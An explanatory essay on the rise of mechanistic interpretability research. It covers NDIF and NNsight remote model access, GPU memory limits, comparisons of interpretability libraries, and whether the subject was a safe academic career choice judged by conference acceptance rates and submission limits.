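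The evidence shows that grant money was available, but not that it persuaded any researchers to relabel their work. Nobody surveyed them about their reasons, and Saphra and Wiegreffe were partly joking. They also had an inside view, as members of the community they describe.

Researchers also used the name simply to show that their work was relevant to the mechanistic community's discussions. When two groups study the same thing but don't read each other's papers, a shared name makes those papers easier to find.

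### How much was new work

Some of the adoption was renaming. In 2024 Mueller, Bau, Belinkov and others released a long survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, as a preprint. According to dblp, its subtitle described a history and theory of "Causal Interpretability". When the survey appeared in a journal in March 2026, the subtitle used "Mechanistic Interpretability" instead. A search of titles for "mechanistic interpretability" would therefore find only the journal version.

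Tegmark's Future of Life Institute profile lists hidden symmetries and modularity as applications of physics and information theory, while the Tegmark AI Safety Group lists the same topics as examples of its "Mechanistic Interpretability research so far".

Bau's lab shows the opposite pattern: the work grew long before the name appeared. Bau's CV lists 4 conference papers for 2022 and 16 for 2025, by which time the lab had many more students. Not all of these papers are about interpretability. Only one of the 16 has "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, and no paper on the CV from before 2025 does. The lab's home page still describes its subject as "the structure and interpretation of deep networks". The group did change what it studied when it moved from image networks to language models, but it had already made a habit of intervening on neurons.

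A proper test would compare each group's papers from before and after it adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability". Readers who could not see the label, authors or date would judge whether each paper explained a model's behaviour through its internal computations. If neither the share of such papers nor the group's total output rose, the group had mostly renamed its work. A rise in either would mean there was new research to explain. The test would also need to include similar groups that never adopted the name, because research on language models was growing everywhere.

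Even this test could not fully separate renamed research from new research, because renaming can lead to new work. A professor who starts calling old research mechanistic may attract PhD students who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and their papers will be new. Finding out how often this happened would require asking the students what they would have worked on instead.

A decline in the subject's popularity may also help show which groups changed their research and which only relabelled it. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that the AI safety community might one day lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some of its funding. The publication Transformer has since reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from part of its own work on the subject. If the name loses its appeal, groups that changed their research to suit students and funders will have more reason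 to change it again than groups that only relabelled theirs, which can drop the name and carry on.

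## Shared tools and access to large models

The best-known university studies from 2022 and 2023 used small models. Meng and colleagues, for example, edited facts in GPT-2 XL, which fits easily on one graphics processor (GPU). Popular chatbots run on much larger models, which academics struggled to study because companies kept the internals of their best models private and few labs had the hardware to run the largest downloadable ones. Shared software, open models and a publicly funded computing service helped with the hardware problem, but only some of them arrived early enough to explain the field's growth.

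### Why large models were out of reach

Most mechanistic methods, including activation patching, require researchers to read and change a model's activations during a run. Commercial services such as ChatGPT and Gemini return an answer but keep the activations on the company's servers. David Bau said in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, from May 2024, that companies hide these computations for efficiency. Their systems exist to serve customers, who have no use for the activations.

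An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Researchers can inspect every part of it, but they have to run it themselves, and the GPUs must hold all the weights in memory before the model can process a single token. The minimum is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

A lab would need at least 11 high-end GPUs to hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and researchers commonly use two bytes for each, so the weights take up 810 GB. A high-end GPU of the time had 80 GB of memory.

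| Model | Parameters | Weights at two bytes each | Minimum number of 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 70 |

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the last model in the table, in July 2026 (Latent Space, 2026). Developers can compress weights, but even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 18 of these GPUs.

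Experiments need more memory than the table shows, because the GPUs must also store activations. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) used five 48 GB GPUs for a 70-billion-parameter model on a pilot server in Germany. Those GPUs have 240 GB of memory in total, and the model's weights take up about 141 GB.

Studying large models takes engineering work as well as hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) estimate in *NNsight and NDIF* that labs with high-end GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Larger models usually have to run across several machines, each holding part of the weights. The output of a single layer may then be split across GPUs, and a researcher who wants to change it has to make the experiment work with the code that splits the model. This can take a PhD student a long time without producing anything to publish.

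University supercomputers have enough GPUs, but they normally assign whole machines to one user for a fixed period. Each researcher then loads a private copy of the model, which sits idle while they think about the results. Universities had no equivalent of Garçon, an internal system that by 2021 let Anthropic's staff inspect and alter large models on remote machines.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

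In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). "Inference" means running a trained model, and "deep" refers to access to the computations inside it. In its announcement, NSF described this as a capability that academia lacked.

Bau leads the project with four other Northeastern professors. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois provides the computing power. The Public Interest Technology University Network, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges, helps train users. According to NDIF, the advisory board includes Sarah Wiegreffe, who co-wrote the history of the two interpretability communities.

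NSF expected the project to help fields from medicine to the humanities, and safety was also one of its reasons for funding it. Eleni Miltsakaki, the programme director for NDIF, said it would help researchers explore what makes language models safe and secure, in line with the White House's executive order on AI at the time. Open Philanthropy also supported six of the NDIF paper's 20 authors.

NDIF's *The Fabric* offers free access to the computing service to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone in the world can download the software, NNsight, and use it on their own hardware.

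NDIF's *Get Started* lists the models NDIF hosts, including several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NDIF also advertises OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and an image generator, and can load other models on request. Users can ask for checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training.

According to a copy of its home page, NDIF runs on one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the eight together hold about 1,130 GB. That is enough for Llama 3.1 405B, but not for the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) as well, even if DeepSeek-R1 is stored at one byte per parameter. This may be why the page lists the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models as "hot" but these two larger models as "warm".

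A student planning a PhD around NDIF would also want to know how long it will last. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* includes NDIF in its review of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data. That programme began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. GovExec (2026) reported in September that it was becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, with a new operations centre. This is encouraging for NDIF's users, but it does not guarantee NDIF funding after the $9 million runs out.

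### A remote experiment, step by step

NNsight extends PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate it with a version of activation patching, the method that Meng and colleagues used to look for stored facts. In simplified form:

```
model = describe("Llama 3.1 8B")     # names and sizes of layers, no weights

run remotely on two prompts:
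    A = "The Colosseum is located in the city of"
    B = "The Louvre is located in the city of"

    state = output of layer 5 for A, at the last token of "Colosseum"
    set output of layer 5 for B, at the last token of "Louvre", to state
    save the most likely next token for B
```

The model completes the second prompt with "Paris" without the intervention, but with "Rome" when it is applied. The activations copied from layer 5 therefore carry enough information about the Colosseum to change the model's answer about the Louvre's location.

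A remote run of this experiment, in the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, goes as follows:

1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model, which gives the name and size of each layer but contains no weights.
2. The researcher writes the intervention as PyTorch code inside a marked block. NNsight records each operation without carrying it out.
3. At the end of the block, NNsight turns the recorded operations into an intervention graph, converts this into text and sends it to NDIF.
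4. NDIF puts the request in a queue for the chosen model, which is already in memory. If the model runs across several GPUs, each one receives the whole graph.
5. The model processes the prompts. When it reaches a layer that appears in the graph, the server carries out the operations for that layer before the run continues.
6. The server returns only the values that the researcher chose to save. The intervention affects nobody else's run, so the next user gets the original model.

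The intervention graph is what lets one person's experiment run inside a shared model. Any neural network's calculation is a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A the set of operations and E the arrows that connect them. An intervention adds a second, smaller graph C′, with its own values V′ and operations A′, and two kinds of connection:

- getters, G ⊆ V × A′, which carry a value from the model into the researcher's operations
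- setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, which carry a value from the researcher's operations back into the model

In the example, a getter reads the Colosseum activations from layer 5, and a setter writes them into the run for the Louvre. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher can use an early layer's output to change a later layer, but not the reverse within a single run, because the later output has not been computed yet.

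Anthropic's Garçon let researchers run any code they liked on the machine that held the model. One person's code could interfere with another's, so every user needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF could let many people share one copy because its intervention graphs contained only operations that the server recognised.

In June 2025 NDIF announced a version of NNsight that let researchers run any code inside the block and examine intermediate values more easily. The November 2026 version of NDIF's *nnsight* shows that adding "remote=True" to an experiment is still enough to send it to the service. A researcher can therefore test an idea on a small model on a laptop, then change the model's name and run it on a large one.

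Returning only the saved values avoids transferring a lot of data. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations per token. At two bytes per activation, that is about 4 MB for every token. A modest experiment with 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens would produce more than 400 GB of activations, although the researcher might need only 1,000 predictions. Researchers who need the activations themselves still have to wait for them, and users of the German pilot, which ran the same software, complained of long downloads.

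### Which models researchers studied

In a paper at ICLR 2025, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined whether lack of access was holding research back. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability by Ferrando and colleagues, then removed surveys, studies of closed or custom models, and anything from before 2019, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics, on which random guessing scores 25%.

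Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more. Better open-weight models existed by then, and a small group of papers used models that scored at least 70%. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Weak models limit what researchers can discover, because researchers cannot find the mechanism behind an ability the model lacks. They can find a circuit in GPT-2 small that explains how it picks the right name in a sentence, but they need a more capable model to study how a model works through a legal problem.

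The survey is stronger evidence of the gap than of its cause. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute part of the gap to engineering and infrastructure problems, which they were building a service to fix. But researchers also had good scientific reasons to choose small models. A team can test every attention head in GPT-2 small and easily compare a new result with the circuits others have already found. Some researchers would have stayed with it even if larger models had been free. The sample also came from the reference list of one survey paper, and the MMLU scores of a few models were estimates based on models of similar size.

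*NDIF*, a 2026 poster that the Northeastern team prepared for neuroscientists, still attributed the focus on small models to limited computing power. But its figures came from the same 184 papers, so it adds no evidence about what researchers did after NDIF opened.

### How much time the service saves

To measure speed, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on 32 sentences from the indirect-object task of Wang and colleagues. They compared NDIF with a machine that had four high-end GPUs and was reserved for one user:

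| Llama 3.1 model and task | Reserved machine | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, loading the model | 6.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 8B, activation patching | 0.3 seconds | 1.0 second |
| 70B, loading the model | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 70B, activation patching | 2.0 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

NDIF saves time only because the model is already loaded. The patching itself takes longer because the request and results travel over the network. The same was true at all eight sizes of another family of models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that remote runs are faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more, which is correct only if loading time is included.

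A researcher loads a model once and may then run hundreds of experiments on it. With the 70-billion-parameter model, NDIF starts about 43 seconds ahead and loses just under 0.4 seconds on each run, so the reserved machine catches up after

(43.6 − 0.7) ÷ (2.369 − 1.992) ≈ 114 runs

Someone who already has four high-end GPUs therefore has little reason to use NDIF for speed. A lab with no such GPUs benefits much more, because it could not run the experiment without NDIF.

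In a test with up to 100 simulated users sharing the 8-billion-parameter model, the median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, because the server handled one request at a time. The developers planned to process several requests at once.

An earlier system, Petals, relies on volunteers who each host some of a model's layers, and a user's run passes from one volunteer's computer to the next. Petals was about as fast as NDIF at ordinary text prediction but much slower at activation patching, because it had to send the activations to the user's computer for editing and then back.

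### Software libraries and open models

Other shared resources came earlier and required less of their users than a supercomputing service. Software libraries were among the first. PyTorch already allows interventions through hooks, functions that it calls whenever data pass through a chosen layer. The researcher has to find the right layer, write the function, attach it, and then remove it so that it doesn't affect later experiments. In one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' examples, switching on three neurons makes Llama 3.1 8B complete "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie". This takes six lines of code with a hook and three with the NNsight library.

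TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, converts different GPT-style language models into one standard format, so code written for one will usually run on another. The conversion slows loading, which takes 21 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6 in NNsight. TransformerLens also handles only transformer language models, while NNsight works with any PyTorch network.

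Researchers at Stanford released pyvene in 2024. Users describe an intervention in a settings file or a short list of options instead of programming each step, which makes experiments easier to share and repeat. The pyvene and NDIF projects also worked together on letting pyvene users run their interventions on NDIF's models, according to Stanford NLP's *NDIF Integration*.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared these libraries on the same machine and found that patching Llama 3.1 8B took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds with each. They advised researchers to choose by convenience. The libraries saved programming time but did not reduce hardware costs, since a lab using TransformerLens or pyvene on its own still had to find GPUs for the model.

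Open model families saved small labs the cost of training their own models. In 2023 the non-profit group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 language models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on public data in the same order and published 154 checkpoints of each. Researchers need checkpoints to find out when an ability appears during training, but companies rarely publish them. With Pythia, a student could watch induction heads form in models of several sizes.

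In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders trained on its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Training a sparse autoencoder requires collecting activations from billions of tokens of text, and the full set took about 15% as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Few university groups could have obtained that much. They could instead download the results and begin by studying what the features did, although they also inherited DeepMind's choices about which models and layers to cover and how to train the autoencoders.

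The tools kept getting easier to use. In October 2025 NDIF opened Workbench, a website for running experiments on its models without writing code. By late 2026 NNsight came with instructions for coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so someone who knew little about the library could have an agent write the experiment. This helps busy researchers, but it also makes it easier to produce the low-effort papers that reviewers at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop complained about in 2026.

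### How many people use NDIF

NDIF does not publish its number of users, and its other figures measure different things. It advertises more than 100 universities and labs, without explaining what qualifies an institution to be counted, and more than 1,000 research citations, though a paper can cite NDIF without having used it. NDIF's citation page lists 32 papers that used the service. Its home page gives a figure of more than 110, but this includes papers that used only the NNsight library. The home page also mentions a Discord chat group with over 1,200 members.

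If both paper counts are roughly right and from about the same time, most researchers who used NNsight ran it on their own hardware. The software seems to be more widely used than the computing service it was built for. NDIF asks authors to report their papers by email, so it has probably missed some.

Even so, 32 papers is a small number compared with the 657 interpretability papers the arXiv search found for 2025 alone. If all 32 had appeared that year and matched the search, they would make up about 5% of the results.

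The German pilot shows demand in more detail, among people whom the US rule mostly excluded. Heithoff and colleagues ran NDIF's software on an eight-GPU server at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences for six weeks in May and June 2025. They advertised free access by email and on Discord, received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers from seven European countries. Activity rose from a few requests in the first weeks to more than 700 on one day near the end.

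Participants gave the service an average of 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, but they ran into frozen models and occasional crashes. The eight GPUs could hold only three models, because two models could not share a GPU. GPT-2 small, which needs less than 1 GB, occupied a 48 GB GPU by itself. Heithoff and colleagues had selected people who already worked on mechanistic interpretability and needed a lot of computing power, so the pilot shows that established researchers found the service useful, but not whether free computing draws new people into the subject.

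### Whether the tools caused the growth

NDIF came too late to have started the growth. The arXiv count was already rising in 2023, and the deadline for the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was in May 2024, the same month that Northeastern announced the grant. At the end of 2024, NDIF was still looking for researchers to test its system with Llama 3.1 405B. It could have contributed to the much larger increase in 2025, but it probably didn't play a major role, because few papers used it.

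Early research did not need access to large models. An ordinary laptop can run the models used in both the indirect-object circuit and grokking studies. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed papers from 2023 onwards and found that most used weak models, so the field was growing while access to large models was still limited.

NSF's decision seems to have been more a result of the field's growth than a cause of it. Bau's group had published well-known work on language models before the award, and a funder is more likely to pay for a national service if it can see who would use it.

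There is a stronger case that the older resources contributed to the growth. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and TransformerLens and Pythia followed in 2022 and 2023, all before the steepest rise in papers. They saved newcomers weeks of programming or the expense of training a model. But ChatGPT's release, new grants and a surge in student interest came in the same years, and the dates alone don't show how much each contributed. Groups with good programmers could also work without the public libraries. For example, Vig and colleagues were intervening on language models in 2020, and Bau wrote the library baukit in 2022.

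Low cost may have mattered more than any particular tool. By 2023 very few universities could afford to train a competitive language model, but a PhD student with one GPU, or none, could make an original discovery about how GPT-2 worked. That would have made interpretability attractive to academics who were falling behind companies in other parts of AI. Nobody has surveyed them about this, so it remains a guess, though it fits the timing and the choice of models.

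Access to large models may still have changed what people studied. NDIF's team says the service has helped research on how language models represent concepts across languages and reason about other people's beliefs, which very small models do badly. The team has also publicised a study by Feucht and colleagues, who found induction heads that copy whole concepts, separate from those that copy tokens. Larger models also help researchers answer the complaint in Mosbach and colleagues' survey that interpretability results did not scale up.

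NDIF's eligibility rule makes it possible to test this by comparing small labs in the US with similar labs in Europe. For each lab, one could record the largest model used in each paper before and after the service opened. If model sizes rose faster in the US, access probably made a difference. The comparison would have to exclude European labs with American collaborators, since those labs could also use NDIF. Asking new authors which tools they used in their first project would help show what role the libraries played.

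### What universities still cannot study

None of these resources gives access to the internals of the leading commercial models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation of NDIF and name GPT-4 and Claude as examples. Researchers inside the companies do have this access. In 2024 a team at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company was then selling. Academics could try the method on an open model, but they could not repeat the experiment on Claude.

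To get around this, the NDIF team has proposed that companies run the same kind of server themselves, accept intervention graphs from approved researchers and return the requested values without releasing the weights. In a July 2024 memo, the Bau Lab presented hosted access as a middle course between closed models, which concentrate knowledge in a few companies, and open ones, which developers cannot withdraw once released. The lab cited Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make sexual images of children and fake pornography. So many people had copied its parameters that the developer could not undo the harm.

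Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider the proposal technically feasible and have encouraged companies to adopt it. Companies would have commercial reasons to hesitate, since activations reveal much more about a model than its answers do, and a competitor might use large numbers of them to imitate the model. Strict limits on what each researcher could download would reduce that risk but would also rule out some experiments, such as training sparse autoencoders on the researcher's own machines.

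Even open models are becoming harder for universities to run. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Its weights would take up 1,400 GB at half a byte per parameter, which is more than NDIF's largest machine can hold.

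## Whether it was a safe choice for an academic career

In 2022 Neel Nanda published an annotated list of favourite papers on mechanistic interpretability, and in a comment under it suggested why so little of this work came from academia. One reason was that it was hard to publish. The results were often qualitative and did not fit a discipline that compares methods on benchmarks. Researchers also had not agreed on how to make progress, which made the quality of a paper hard to judge. Nanda thought that a good supervisor should probably discourage a PhD student from such a subject, within reason, because looking after the student's career is part of the job.

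The same comment noted hopefully that a few mechanistic papers were under review at ICLR. ICLR 2023 accepted at least two, the indirect-object study and the grokking study, the latter with Nanda as first author. By 2025 the three biggest machine learning conferences were accepting hundreds of interpretability papers, so a student whose supervisor had talked them out of the subject in 2022 might reasonably have resented the advice.

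But a run of accepted papers is not a career. The claim that interpretability had become a safe choice depends on three premises:

1. Venues that count for an academic career accept competent interpretability work.
2. Those papers lead to a PhD place, an academic job or, failing that, a good job in industry.
3. The demand lasts at least as long as a PhD.

Whether interpretability was a safe career choice also depends on the alternative. It could be much safer than other kinds of AI safety research and still be riskier than ordinary machine learning.

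### Whether reviewers would accept the work

Some of the obstacles Nanda described shrank. The indirect-object circuit gave researchers a shared test case, and ICML 2025 included a benchmark for mechanistic methods. Disagreement over methods has lasted longer. It came up in Mosbach and colleagues' 2024 survey, and Moshkovitz and colleagues were still asking for firmer foundations in 2026.

Authors can also submit to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers all year, instead of to a conference. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, editors should accept a paper if the evidence supports its claims and some readers would want to know the findings, even if its contribution is modest. This suits a careful study of one circuit in one model, which may not improve any benchmark result. Researchers can also present selected TMLR papers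 at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML.

Some other safety subjects had far fewer papers at the main conferences than interpretability did. The AI Safety Research Tracker found 657 main-track papers on interpretability from 2019 to 2026, compared with 9 on AI control and 5 on model organisms. A student working on control would have had few earlier papers to build on and few reviewers who had written about the subject.

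Hardly anyone may have submitted control papers, so the conferences weren't necessarily turning them away. The tracker also lists each paper under only one subdomain, so a study of how to catch a model sabotaging its work could be among the 53 papers on monitoring.

### Acceptance rates

The number of papers a conference accepts on a subject depends on how many are submitted as well as the acceptance rate, so a subject with many accepted papers may still be hard to publish in. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, used software to sort 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 by topic. Two of their topics show how poorly the number of accepted papers can reflect the acceptance rate. They are graph neural networks, which process data about connections, such as those in molecules or social networks, and test-time scaling,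 which lets a model do more computation before it answers.

| Topic and year | Submissions | Acceptance rate | Accepted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural networks, 2025 | 416 | 28.6% | 119 |
| Test-time scaling, 2025 | 34 | 55.9% | 19 |
| Graph neural networks, 2026 | 444 | 19.8% | 88 |
| Test-time scaling, 2026 | 323 | 37.5% | 121 |

In 2025 ICLR accepted about six times as many papers on graph neural networks as on test-time scaling, but a paper on test-time scaling was almost twice as likely to be accepted.

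Across the 146 topics with enough papers to compare, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% to 46.0%, with an average of 30.4%. Xu and colleagues do not discuss interpretability separately. ICLR authors have assigned each paper to an official primary area since 2024, so it should be possible to compare interpretability's acceptance rate with the conference average. According to Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, that average was 30.9% in 2024, 31.7% in 2025 and 27.0% in 2026. Paper counts alone cannot show that interpretability was easier to publish than other subjects. The ACL track's slightly favourable figures from 2020 are too old to settle the question, and they come from the NLP tradition.

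There is some indirect evidence that new subjects do well. Xu and colleagues picked out ten emerging topics, which had at most five papers in 2023 but at least 30 in 2025 and 50 in 2026. They compared these with ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking:

| Group | Acceptance rate, 2025 | Acceptance rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten emerging topics | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| Ten established topics | 27.5% | 24.6% |

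If every attempt had the same chance of success, a paper at the 2026 rates would need about 3.1 submissions on average in the emerging group (1 ÷ 0.325) and 4.1 in the established one (1 ÷ 0.246). One extra submission can easily take a student several months.

I would not lean on this too heavily, a cautious supervisor might say, and there are good reasons for the caution.

The emerging topics are those that grew, and a student choosing a subject in 2023 could not have known which ones would. Interpretability as a whole is also much older than any topic in that group, even if the mechanistic label is not. The emerging topics' advantage was also shrinking, as their acceptance rate fell by 8.0 percentage points in a year, compared with 3.7 for the whole conference.

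Topic seems to make some difference even between papers that reviewers rate equally. Xu and colleagues modelled the chance of acceptance, P, as

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = α + β · score + γ · year + δ(topic)

If topic made no difference to the decision once the score and year were known, every δ would be zero. Adding the topic terms improved the fit more than chance usually would (p = 0.005, or 0.028 in a stricter version that counted each paper once). Among 2026 papers with an average score of about 5 out of 10, the typical gap in acceptance between two topics was about 6 percentage points. Some of that gap may be fair, because different groups of reviewers may mean different things by a 5.

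The people on a paper probably matter more than its topic. In a post about its submission policies for 2027, ICLR reports that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the programme committee, the body of researchers who review for the conference. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. The overall acceptance rate was 27.4%, according to ICLR (2026). If hardly any of the other papers missed out on full review, their acceptance rate r follows from

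27.4% ≈ 0.8r + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5r, which gives r ≈ 31%

and the rate for papers without a committee member comes out at about 12%. Adding an experienced name to a weak paper would not close that gap, since experienced researchers tend to write better papers and to keep their names off bad ones. But it is far wider than the gap between the emerging and established topics. A student with a good supervisor in an unfashionable subject may well have had better odds than someone working alone on interpretability.

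### From papers to jobs

ICLR's organisers say that one purpose of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure and grants. They call publication an "intermediate quality signal" because the true impact of research may take years to appear. Papers therefore do affect careers, but this is little evidence of whether hiring committees value interpretability papers as much as papers on other subjects.

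Most of the evidence on whether it was a safe choice is testimony. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, the effort to make AI act according to human values, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Interpretability had an advantage because a reviewer or hiring committee could value a paper on how a model handles grammar without having a view on whether AI might destroy humanity.

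Saphra remarked that academia had plenty of students, which makes it easier for professors to recruit but harder for applicants to get a place. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, rose about 20-fold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. MATS covers AI safety in general and is not a PhD programme, but many of its applicants probably apply to PhD programmes too.

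The faculty appointments of Saphra, Mueller and Elazar are encouraging, though their NLP backgrounds may have helped them more than mechanistic interpretability did. The number of similar candidates who applied and failed is also unknown, so these appointments don't show how likely a candidate was to get a faculty job.

By 2025, Nanda no longer suggested that supervisors should steer students elsewhere. A guide that Nanda updated that September recommends that newcomers apply to academic labs and mentoring programmes, and for jobs and funding. It leaves readers to decide whether to do a PhD, and describes good public work as the best credential for both PhD and job applications. Nanda has a strong interest in the subject, though, and admits to being biased about it.

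Industry is the usual fallback. Samuel Marks, for example, went from a postdoc with David Bau to Anthropic. But people who mainly want to work at an AI company may not need a doctorate, as participants pointed out in a 2024 online debate about whether AI safety researchers undervalue PhDs. They wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people with only a bachelor's or master's degree, and that Google DeepMind had required a PhD for research scientists but not research engineers, and was relaxing that requirement. One participant had joined OpenAI after learning to do research without much mentorship, but warned others not to generalise from such an unusual case.

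The main disagreement in the debate was over who would train researchers. One side argued that only universities could produce good researchers in large numbers over the next few years, while the other was willing to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities would. Neither side had figures. A defender of PhDs also noted that professors willing to supervise safety research kept leaving for industry. Their departures could leave students without a supervisor partway through a PhD.

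A PhD is expensive if the alternative is a job at one of these companies. Transformer puts the average computer science stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. Someone who could have earned that salary straight away gives up about four years' worth of it over a five-year degree. Most applicants could not have earned it straight away, and for them the PhD may make the job possible.

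Moving from a company back to a university could be harder. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers before publication, and that this affected which projects people took on. A researcher who spends three years on work that the employer won't release has little to show an academic hiring committee.

As of December 2026, good data on career outcomes can hardly exist, because almost nobody who chose the subject because of its growth after 2022 has had time to finish a PhD or come up for tenure. A student who started a five-year PhD in autumn 2022 would finish in 2027. US assistant professors usually come up for tenure after about six years, so Bau, who joined Northeastern in 2022, would normally do so around 2028, and someone who opened a lab in 2025 would do so in the 2030s.

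### Students and untenured faculty

A PhD student needs a few good papers and one job offer. If interpretability goes out of fashion halfway through the PhD, the student can move to a related subject, where the early papers still count and most of the skills, such as running experiments on language models, still apply.

Changing direction is harder for an assistant professor, who commits several students at once when starting a lab. The professor also has to win grants and, at tenure time, persuade senior academics elsewhere to write letters of support. Abundant student interest helps with recruitment but not with these letters. Senior academics' views are also the least well known, since Mosbach and colleagues' survey reached only five full professors.

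Funding prospects were also mixed. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field rely on donors, many with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. Interpretability was in a better position than most safety subjects because it could attract both donor and federal money, including $9 million from NSF for NDIF. A professor who depended on one large donor would be more vulnerable if that donor's priorities changed.

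Some academics also worry about relevance. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models, although access varies within companies and some employees report having little more access than academics. Open models and NDIF reduce this problem for interpretability but don't remove it.

### Crowding and limits on submissions

The growth that made interpretability look like a safe choice also brought competition. The specialist workshop at ICML 2026 had about 200 poster places for 801 submissions. The main conferences were also struggling with the number of submissions. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, up 68% from 11,603 the year before (ICLR, 2025).

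Fast growth does not necessarily make a subject harder to publish in. Xu and colleagues checked whether acceptance rates at ICLR fell most in the fastest-growing areas between 2024 and 2026, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.05). Submissions on datasets and benchmarks, for instance, grew by 459%, while their acceptance rate fell by only 3.6 points. The check covered at most 21 areas, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

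However, interpretability may have a reputation problem. ICLR's post on its 2027 policies points readers to an article about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability" by the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models. Both words refer to AI-generated research on poorly chosen questions. Reviewers who have read many bad interpretability papers may be slower to trust a good one, though nobody seems to have measured this.

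Organisers have responded to the flood of papers with limits on how much each person can submit:

| Venue | Limit |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers per author, and one paper per author if nobody on it is qualified to review |
| AISTATS 2027 | 12 papers per author, and three for authors with no earlier paper at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS or AISTATS |
| TMLR | a yearly budget for each author, doubled for reviewers and editors |

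ICLR describes its second limit as a one-paper rule for new authors, but a first-year student could still submit two papers with an experienced supervisor, so the limit affects people who work without one. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, applies its lower limit to individuals regardless of what their co-authors have published. A student with several ACL papers would still count as a newcomer at AISTATS, which is a slight disadvantage for people who came to interpretability through NLP.

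TMLR gives each author a yearly submission quota, and each paper uses part of it depending on how many authors the paper has. The settings seem to allow about two solo papers a year, or nine papers with nine authors each. Rejected papers also count toward the quota.

*An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, from ACL Rolling Review, reports that ACL's committees were considering limits on submissions for the first time in the association's history. For 2026, ICML instead required anyone with four or more papers to help run the review process. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that arXiv has decided to cap individuals' preprint submissions.

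Few PhD students write enough papers for these caps to matter. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR authors exceeded 20 submissions in 2026, and none had more than 20 accepted. The one-paper rule matters more, because independent researchers and people from outside machine learning did much of the early mechanistic work. Someone in that position can send ICLR only one paper in 2027, so a university place, or at least an established collaborator, becomes more valuable. ICLR's organisers also worry that the rule will tempt senior researchers to put their names on papers they had no part in.

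### Whether the demand would last

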